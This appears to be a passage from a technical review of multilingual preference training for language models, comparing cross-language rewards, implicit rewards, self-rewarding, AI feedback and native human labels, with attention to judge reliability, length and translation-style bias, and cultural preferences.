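A reader may conclude from the raw column that, on average, GPT-4 chose the trained model's responses more often after each round, but the column doesn't show why.

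The length-controlled column supports the narrower claim that the first round improved the responses in some way besides length, which could include answering in the right language. The test detected no further improvement from the second round. Over both rounds, about 40% of the raw gain remains after correcting for length.

Spanish ended 1.6 points below where it started, but the drop could be chance. The test has 805 requests per language, so a win rate of about 17% has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of up to about 1.9 points. There is no sign of improvement either, although the raw rate rose by 3.1 points. The lack of improvement is to be expected, since the Spanish labels had a reward accuracy of only 0.57.

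The gains in Russian (7.2 points) and German (4.4) are too large to be due to chance, but the 0.8-point fall in the average during the second round could be. A developer should still keep the first-round model, because the second round used as much computation as the first and its only measurable effect was longer answers.

The length correction can also remove real improvement. If a longer answer is better because it covers a step that the shorter one missed, the regression may attribute some of that improvement to length. The true gain could therefore be larger than the length-controlled figure, and people would have to read the responses to find out whether it is.

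### Choosing a second judge

When Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o as the judge, the average win rate rose from 19.84% to 31.00% and then 32.00%, so the result doesn't depend on one version of GPT-4. But these are raw win rates, and both judges come from OpenAI, so they may both favour longer responses. Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-4o with settings calibrated for GPT-4 Turbo.

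Judges also tend to favour whichever response they read first. To control for this, Yang and colleagues ran separate head-to-head comparisons between successive versions of the model and showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders. A response counted as the winner only if it won twice, or won once and drew once. The second round improved the model in every language by this test, but the test didn't correct for length, and the length-controlled win rates fell in three of the five training languages.

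Multilingual studies often use judges from only one model family. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual work. Fifteen used a single model family, and ten of those used a GPT model as the only judge.

Asking the same judge repeatedly is a poor substitute for adding a second judge. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) found that repeated votes in one language performed about as well as a single verdict. Votes across several languages were unstable and did substantially worse than a single verdict on two of the benchmarks.

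### How far to trust judges outside English

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five models as judges on matching material from five tasks, covering 25 languages in all. The models judged reference answers, so a perfect judge would have accepted every answer in every language. Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

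They put the average at about 0.3, but the individual results they list average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Consistency was worst in languages with little text, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

These figures look worse than they are, because kappa can be low even when verdicts almost always agree, if the judge gives nearly every answer the same verdict. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to reading questions, with a kappa of 0.14. At that acceptance rate, its verdicts in two languages would agree about 95% of the time by chance, and the kappa implies that they agreed 96% of the time. GPT-4o's results on maths are more worrying. It accepted 85% of the correct answers with a kappa of 0.24, which implies that its verdicts in two languages differed about one time in five.

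A judge like that can't reliably show whether a model's Russian is as good as its English. Win rates are safer because they compare responses within one language.

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of comparison directly in *M-RewardBench*. They took about 2,900 pairs of English responses for which people had confirmed which response was better, and translated them into 23 languages with Google Translate. People then checked the translations and removed prompts that had translated badly or made sense only in English. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it picks the response that people preferred.

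| Judge or reward | Average (%) | Spanish (%) | Russian (%) | German (%) | French (%) | Lowest language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.5 | 84.7 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 81.9 (Persian) |
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 81.9 | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.9 | 79.2 (Korean) |
| Tülu 2 13B, implicit reward | 68.1 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 72.2 | 57.5 (Persian) |

Models that wrote out a verdict scored an average of 3% lower in other languages than in English. Separate reward models and implicit rewards scored more than 8% lower. So the GPT judges are about as good in LIDR's training languages as in most others, and an implicit reward would be a poor final test of a model trained on implicit rewards.

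Most of the disagreements between languages were on chat, which includes translated requests from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, the two tests used for most of the LIDR and ICR results. The scores also depend on the set-up. In a later study, GPT-4o scored 85.8% on the same benchmark and 71.9% on MM-Eval, another test of judges, which covers 18 languages.

Random mistakes by a judge mostly hide improvement. If a judge is right with probability a, and the trained model's response is really better in a share p of comparisons, the judge will prefer it in a share

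(1 − a) + (2a − 1) · p

A true rise of 10 points shows up as 6.7 points when a = 0.835 and as 4.4 when a = 0.719. Mistakes biased in one direction are more dangerous because they can create a false improvement. Length is one source of such bias, and translated style may be another.

### Does the judge reward translated style?

LIDR's chosen responses in other languages are all translations from English, so the model may learn translationese, the wording and structure that translation leaves behind. The test requests are also translations. If the judge scores that style higher, the model's score will rise even if its advice doesn't improve.

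Yang and colleagues reply that the model translates its own training responses, while other systems translated the benchmarks, so the two kinds of text differ. They add that language models translate more naturally than older systems and leave fewer traces of translation. But they also list these traces as a limitation of the method.

Their first point addresses a different concern, that the training data resembles the test data. A judge biased towards translated text could reward it regardless of which system translated it.

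*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different team from those behind *CroCo* and *CM-Align*) tested for this preference in 30 languages. For 200 items per language, GPT-4o chose between a human-written text and a version machine-translated into another language and back. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and kept only the consistent verdicts. They measured bias as the share of those verdicts that favoured the machine-translated version.

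GPT-4o showed little bias in languages with plenty of text, but much more in languages where text is scarce. It also tended to prefer versions whose internal representations were closer to those of English, and versions that were easier to predict from an English translation. LIDR's translated responses could easily have both properties.

A rise towards 0.5, though, may mean only that the judge is weak in the language, because a judge that couldn't distinguish the two versions would score about 0.5. A score above 0.5 would show a preference for translation. One fine-tuned judge in the study scored 0.25, so it still chose the human version in three out of four consistent verdicts.

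Yang and colleagues are probably right that translated style explains little of the gain in Spanish, French, German and Russian, though not for the reasons they give. GPT-4o has little of this bias in languages with so much text. Their results in Bengali and Swahili deserve more suspicion.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a judge, DIBJudge, to ignore the two properties. Across three datasets, it reduced the measured bias by an average of 56% to 80% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 91.4% on M-RewardBench. DIBJudge would be a more informative second judge for LIDR than another GPT model.

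### Native requests and native speakers

Professional translators produced the Spanish requests in X-AlpacaEval from English, so the Spanish should read well. But requests first written in English won't include many questions about Spanish rental law or school exams. The other tests that Yang and colleagues used for LIDR and ICR are also translations.

A developer can test the model on a few hundred requests written by speakers of the language, of the kind they would really send. For French, the developer could use requests that visitors typed into compar:IA. If the trained model beats the seed model on translated requests but not on these, what it learned is of little use to its intended users.

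Speakers should also judge the responses, in shuffled order and without knowing which model wrote which. If they prefer the trained model in 60% of comparisons, about 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split. For a 55% preference, the number rises to nearly 800. The developer can also use these ratings to check the model judge. If it disagrees with the speakers mostly when it has picked the longer response, its win rates favour the model that writes longer responses.

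Neither the LIDR paper nor the ICR paper reports human ratings of responses. Yang and colleagues justify using GPT-4 by citing earlier findings that its verdicts match people's well, but that research was mainly on English. Elhady and colleagues and Liu and colleagues mostly score answers against an answer key, so their main results depend much less on a judge's preferences. Wu and colleagues, who transferred separate reward models between languages, did ask people to compare responses.

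This gap is common. Of the 33 papers in the survey, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but some did so only where it was easiest. One team built a dialogue judge for five languages and checked it against human judgments only in English. The survey also cites evidence that model judges agree less with people in Bengali and Odia, and on responses that depend on local culture.

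### Languages and tasks left out of training

LIDR's gains in languages left out of training also appeared in head-to-head comparisons. In Chinese, the first-round model's wins exceeded its losses by 32.2 percentage points, and the second-round model beat the first by 22.4.

Such gains need the language check as well. On maths problems, the seed model used the wrong language in 33.6% of its Chinese answers and 28.0% of its Japanese ones, even though the prompt named the language. Supervised training on translated English answers, with no Japanese in the data, cut the Japanese figure to 2.0%. Accuracy in Japanese rose by only 7.2 points, so answering in the right language transferred much better than solving the problems.

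Testing on new tasks is as important as testing on new languages, because LIDR training on easy maths problems lowered most of the Qwen models' scores on harder problems.

### What "no alignment tax" means

Preference training can make a model worse at things it could already do, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Yang and colleagues checked for it with four multiple-choice benchmarks and concluded that neither LIDR nor ICR had caused any. These are the average changes after two rounds, in percentage points:

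| Benchmark | Reported standard error | Change with LIDR | Change with ICR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.4 | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.5 | +0.39 | +0.26 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | +0.93 | +0.21 |
| TruthfulQA, one true answer | 1.7 | +0.55 | +0.13 |
| TruthfulQA, several true answers | 1.6 | +0.89 | +0.13 |

Every change is smaller than the standard error of a single score, so none of them is evidence of improvement. If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error about 1.4 times that of each score. The 95% interval for LIDR's change is then −3.1 to +4.9 points on ARC and −1.0 to +1.4 on MMLU. These results rule out a large loss of general knowledge, but they are too imprecise to detect a loss of a point or two in school science.

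These intervals are probably too wide, because the reported errors appear to be for a single language instead of the average, and both models answered the same questions. A developer with the individual answers can estimate the error more precisely by counting only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. ARC has about 1,170 questions per language. If the seed model got 30 right that the trained model missed, and the trained model got 30 right that the seed model missed, the standard error of the change would be √60/1,170, or 0.7 points, about a third of the earlier figure.

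More precise scores would still measure only what the benchmarks test. In all four, the model chooses among given answers to questions that ChatGPT translated from English. A model could keep its scores on all of them and still become worse at writing a long explanation in Russian.

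## Choosing between cross-language rewards, human labels, AI feedback and self-rewarding

Suppose a model has written two Russian replies to someone whose father has just died, and a developer needs to label one as chosen. A Russian speaker, a larger model or the model that wrote the replies could decide. If one reply is a translation of the model's English answer, LIDR would label it as chosen without anyone reading either. The training that follows is much the same in each case, but the model learns different mistakes and preferences depending on where the label comes from.

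### AI feedback from written principles

Developers were replacing human labels with AI feedback before anyone tried cross-language rewards. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used AI feedback to make an assistant less harmful. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers. The model criticised each answer according to a written principle and rewrote it, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

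In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a model picked the better one according to a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to assistants trained on human labels of harm.

People still wrote the roughly ten principles and many of the harmful requests, and they labelled which answers were more helpful. Bai and colleagues wrote that developers should adapt the principles to where people will use the model.

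### Self-rewarding

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used the model they were training as its own judge. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a much larger model than most in this field, on 3,200 English requests with human-written answers. They also trained it on 1,630 examples of grading, keeping only those that ranked the answers in the same order as people had. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each request and graded each answer three times. They then used DPO to train it to prefer the highest-graded answer to the lowest.

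Over two rounds of DPO, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its judging also improved slightly, agreeing with people on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%.

The average answer also grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552, and the win rates aren't corrected for length. The researchers also favoured the later versions in a blind comparison of answers to 50 requests, so length probably doesn't fully explain the win rates. But the model's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly on maths.

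The model's grading also depends heavily on the instructions it is given. Before it had seen any grading examples, it agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs with one set of instructions and 26.6% with another.

### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

Yuan and colleagues tested the judge on answers that people had written, but in training the judge grades the model's own latest answers. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models do that, using GPT-5's verdicts as the standard. On safety questions, Llama-3.1-8B initially judged 84.8% of its own answers correctly. Three rounds of self-rewarding raised the share of good answers from 89.9% to 92.2%.

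The researchers then reversed some of the model's correct verdicts at random. Reversing 5% of them reduced the gain to 0.3 points, and reversing 15% turned it into a loss of 13.3 points.

Most of that loss came from letting the judge change along with the model. When Zhu and colleagues kept the judge frozen, the first round was the same. Over the next two rounds, the share of good answers fell by a further 12.8 points with the changing judge and by only 0.1 with the frozen one. A developer who wants the seed model to judge its own answers should therefore use a frozen copy as the judge. ICR freezes only half of its judge, because its reference model stays fixed but the model compared with it changes every round.

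A real judge's mistakes aren't random, though. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) planted errors in good answers, such as a database command that deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Two models tried to improve the answers, with and without feedback about the problem. In cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the error, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred that revision 80.9% of the time when Qwen3-8B wrote it, but only 54.6% of the time when the stronger Gemini 3 Flash did.

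With feedback from real English conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. These are less reliable because a model labelled which revisions had fixed the problem. Its labels agreed only weakly with people's, although the agreement was strong on the planted errors.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions. It was right 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same error without help, and 72.2% when it needed feedback. So a model judging revisions tends to miss the mistakes it can't correct itself. This is a serious problem for self-rewarding in a weak language, where labels for those mistakes would be the most useful.

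LIDR partly avoids this problem. The English answer may include something the Russian answer omits, and the label is correct whether or not the model can detect the omission. But LIDR doesn't catch a false claim that appears in both languages.

A judge from another company is better, but it isn't fully independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges also give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy.

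Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This gives 10/2.89, or about 3.5, which matches the paper's figure. Adding more such judges could never raise the result above 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

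### DICE, or self-rewarding without grades

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the model's grades with its implicit reward in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. Their method, DICE, starts from a model already trained on preferences with DPO. The model writes 16 answers to each request, and the answers with the highest and lowest implicit reward, after a penalty for length, are used in the next round of DPO. ICR later extended the use of implicit rewards to other languages.

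DICE also mixes in pairs from the original preference data, so that the model doesn't train only on pairs it ranked itself. For one of the two models in the study, an equal mix of the two kinds of pairs worked best.

These are length-controlled win rates on the English AlpacaEval benchmark. Yang and colleagues started from the Llama model in their main ICR experiment.

| Training | Zephyr-7B, round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Llama-3-8B, round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) |
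|---|---|---|---|---|
| More DPO on the original pairs | 13.4 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| The model grades its own answers | 15.4 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
| DICE | 19.0 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

Zephyr started at 12.7% and Llama at 18.2%. An implicit reward rarely produces a tie, whereas Chen and colleagues suggest that grades from 0 to 5 are too coarse to separate answers that are all fairly good.

They also compared the implicit reward with a separate reward model trained on the same preference data. On 500 pairs of answers written by the model itself, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's choice 69.8% of the time, and the separate reward model agreed 62.4% of the time. Razin and colleagues found the opposite on chat, but they used answers from other sources. An implicit reward may work best on the model's own writing, which is what ICR scores.

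DICE added 9.4 points to Llama's English win rate, while ICR added about 4 when it trained the same model in five languages. DICE used about three times as many English pairs per round and reused the original data, so the comparison doesn't show that training in the other languages reduced the English gain.

The method still depends on its first preference data. Chen and colleagues warn that later rounds can collapse if training on that data goes badly. Even when it went well, they saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

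### CONGRAD, or self-rewarding in ten languages

When a model trains in several languages at once, a pair that improves its Chinese may make its German worse. *CONGRAD* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove such pairs from multilingual self-rewarding. The model answers 100 requests in each of ten languages and grades its own answers. The grading instructions are always in English, since the model follows English instructions best.

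Each language's pairs push the model's parameters in some average direction, called a gradient. Two languages conflict if their gradients point in partly opposite directions, which makes their dot product negative. CONGRAD then subtracts the conflicting part from each:

g₁ ← g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and its English gradient is (3, 1) and its Chinese gradient is (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. The subtraction changes them to (2.8, 1.4) and (−0.7, 2.1), and their sum, (2.1, 3.5), is the shared direction. In the next round, CONGRAD keeps the half of each language's pairs whose gradients are most closely aligned with this direction. A Chinese pair with gradient (0, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.86 to it and would probably be kept, while one with gradient (−2, 1) has a similarity of −0.08 and would probably be dropped.

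GPT-4o compared the trained models with their seed models. After five rounds, Llama-3-8B won 73.2% of comparisons with the filter and 66.5% without it. Gemma-2-2B peaked at 69.2% with the filter and 59.5% without it, though its win rate with the filter had dropped to 66.4% by the fifth round.

A much simpler filter achieved most of this. Keeping the half of the pairs where the model's own two grades differed most gave 70.6% for Llama and at best 67.7% for Gemma. The full method adds only about 10% to training time, but a developer could reasonably try the simple filter first.

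Training in many languages at once helped the smaller model, Gemma. When Li and colleagues trained it in one language at a time, its average win rate fell from 49.1% in the first round to 38.1% in the fifth. Training in all ten languages together kept the win rate between 57% and 60%, even without a filter.

Filtering for agreement between languages will tend to remove local preferences along with the noise. For example, CONGRAD dropped a pair of answers to a Chinese request for a description of a special dinner. The chosen answer described a family reunion with dumplings made from a grandmother's secret recipe, and the rejected one described a banquet with roast beef and gem-encrusted walls. Li and colleagues accept that the pair is valid data, but CONGRAD dropped it because its gradient conflicted with the shared direction.

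### Labels from how a response was produced

A developer can also create preference pairs without a judge by producing one response in a way that should make it better than the other. RLCD, a method from 2023, gives a model two versions of a prompt, one encouraging the desired quality and the other its opposite, and labels the response to the first version as preferred. SPIN, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, treats an answer written by a person as better than the model's latest attempt.

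LIDR belongs to this family, but it uses the language of origin instead of the prompt or the author. These methods share the weakness that they also reward any other difference caused by how the responses were produced, which with LIDR could be translated style. SPIN also runs out of signal, much as LIDR does, once the model writes as well as the people it imitates.

ICR reuses a judgement of quality that the model learned in English. Answer-matching methods need answers that a script can compare, but no judgement of quality.

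### What each method still takes from outside

None of these methods is free of human or outside help:

| Method | What decides which response is better | Outside help it still uses |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | A model applying written principles | About ten principles, human labels for helpfulness, harmful requests written by people |
| Self-rewarding | The model's own grades | 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples checked against human rankings |
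| DICE | The model's implicit reward | The original preference data, both before and during training |
| CONGRAD | The model's own grades, then agreement between gradients | An instruction-tuned seed model and 1,000 machine-translated prompts |
| LIDR, general requests | The language a response came from | An instruction-tuned seed model and 1,000 machine-translated prompts |
| LIDR, maths | The language a response came from | The same kind of seed model, plus correct answers to filter the problems |
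| ICR | An implicit reward learned in English | About 60,000 English comparisons labelled by AI, and 3,000 machine-translated prompts |
| MPO | The strength of the model's preference for refusing in English | A safety-trained model, 100 requests with unsafe answers, machine translation |
| Matching final answers | Agreement between languages | 1,000 English questions without answers |
| PASMR | Agreement with the model's English answer | Correct answers and a larger model's translations, in the first stage |
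| DCO | The model's probabilities in another language | Questions and candidate answers that already exist in both languages |

LIDR needs no new labels, but the English answers it treats as preferred already reflect the preference data that Meta used to train the instruction-tuned seed model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Why labels from each language still matter

People disagree about what a good answer is, and models trained mainly on English preferences represent only some of their views. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among four answers to everyday requests in their own languages. The answers differed in whether they expressed traditional or religious values or secular ones, and in whether they stressed self-expression or economic and physical security.

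People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the 21 models in the study nearly always gave secular, self-expressive answers in English. Those answers covered only 41% of people's preferences. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some gave more traditional and security-minded answers.

LIDR could train away that shift in Hindi. If a model mentions faith when comforting a bereaved person in Hindi but not in English, LIDR labels the secular answer as chosen, whichever answer the person would have wanted. ICR might also favour the secular answer, through preferences it learned from English comparisons.

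Human labels don't help either if the answers being compared don't include the kind people prefer. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled from one model contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that stressed security. DPO and three other training methods couldn't learn these preferences from such sets. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the shares rose to 60% and 53%, and all four methods did better. ICR has the same limitation, because its reward can only select from the ten sampled answers.

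The team used this sampling method to collect and release 233,319 human comparisons from the five countries. Such data is still rare, and labels from native speakers aren't necessarily representative. The Indonesian comparisons in *IndoPref* (2025), for example, were labelled by a small number of annotators with fairly similar backgrounds.

Reward models also have trouble with cultural differences. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested them on ten cultures by having them pick the one suitable answer out of four. The best model was right 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Models did consistently well on safety and worst on values, and they were weaker in languages with less text. Their scores also depended more on surface features, such as an explicit mention of the culture, than on whether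 the content suited that culture.

The same study trained models with 17 reward models. Reward models' scores on this cultural test predicted fairly well which trained models would do best on cultural tasks (r² above 0.6), while their scores on M-RewardBench, whose pairs come from translated English data, predicted almost nothing (r² below 0.1). A reward model that scores well on a translated test may therefore still be a poor choice for local advice.

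What counts as harmful also varies by place. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and Ermis (2024) collected harmful requests in different languages and had people mark each harm as global or local. Bomb-making instructions are dangerous anywhere, but a rumour that could start a riot in one city may look harmless to an annotator abroad. Their training results in six languages suggest that developers can reduce both kinds of harm with little loss of general ability.

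### When the alternative is no labels at all

There is a strong case for native labels, but for most languages nobody is about to collect them. compar:IA needed government backing and 300,000 visitors to collect them for French alone. If a developer has no budget for Latvian labels, rejecting a cross-language reward because it carries English preferences leaves Latvian speakers with the seed model, which learned many of the same preferences and writes worse Latvian.

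Many faults also have little to do with culture. Nearly everyone who asks in Latvian wants an answer in Latvian, with correct facts and no missing steps. Imperfect labels can help correct these faults, as long as the labels' mistakes are random.

This reasoning fails when the mistakes in the labels share the same bias. If every label on grief prefers a secular reply, more labels will only strengthen the model's preference for secular replies. The argument from scarcity is therefore convincing for language, accuracy and completeness, but much weaker for values.

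Developers also have options between a full set of native labels and none. They can train on preference data in many languages together, as *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) did. They can also buy a few hundred native judgements to test a reward. That is too few to train on with much effect, but about 400 are enough to check whether the reward is right more often than chance. If it is, the developer can apply it to thousands of pairs. Written principles for an AI judge cost even less. Ten Latvian speakers could agree on a page of them in a week, although the developer would have to check that the judge applies them properly in Latvian.

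### Which signal to use

The choice is easiest for arithmetic. An English answer key also works for Swahili and is the best reward where one exists. Without a key, rewarding matching answers works nearly as well on problems the model can usually solve. The developer should keep the training short and watch accuracy on a labelled sample for signs of collapse. Self-grading is a poor choice for maths.

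For general chat, a developer should start with any existing human comparisons, and French now has more than one dataset of them. If there are none and the translated English answers clearly beat the direct ones, one round of LIDR needs few resources and is probably worth trying. If the two are about equally good, ICR is the better option, provided the developer has both the English-trained model and the version from before its preference training. If the earlier version is missing, a separate reward model trained on English comparisons is a good substitute. Ordinary AI feedback from a strong multilingual judge may beat all of these, but no study has compared them under the same conditions. The judge should stay frozen during training, whichever one is used.

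Refusals carry over well from English when the harm is the same everywhere. MPO made Llama-3.1-8B much safer with only 100 requests, and reward models are most reliable on safety. For harms specific to one place, the requests need to be written by people who live there. The developer should also check that the model still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. *mR3* lists PolyGuardMix, a safety dataset that covers 17 languages.

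People should judge answers to requests for advice that depends on local customs or values. Developers should remove these requests from the data for LIDR, ICR and consistency rewards, and ask local speakers to compare answers that differ in more than wording. Several speakers should label each set of answers because people within a country disagree, and the developer has to decide whether the model should give a majority view, offer several views or ask the user. If the budget covers human labels for only one kind of request, developers should use it for this kind.

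Preference training of any kind may be premature in languages with very little text. ICR barely improved Llama's Swahili, and Li and colleagues suspect that such languages need more text in pretraining. But a language doesn't have to be large to benefit. In Latvian, Lithuanian, Slovak and Slovenian, their trained Llama beat its seed model in 75% to 81% of comparisons. A developer can check whether a language is ready by asking a few speakers to read the seed model's answers. If most are unusable, preference training would mostly compare bad answers, and the money is better spent on text and on answers written by speakers.
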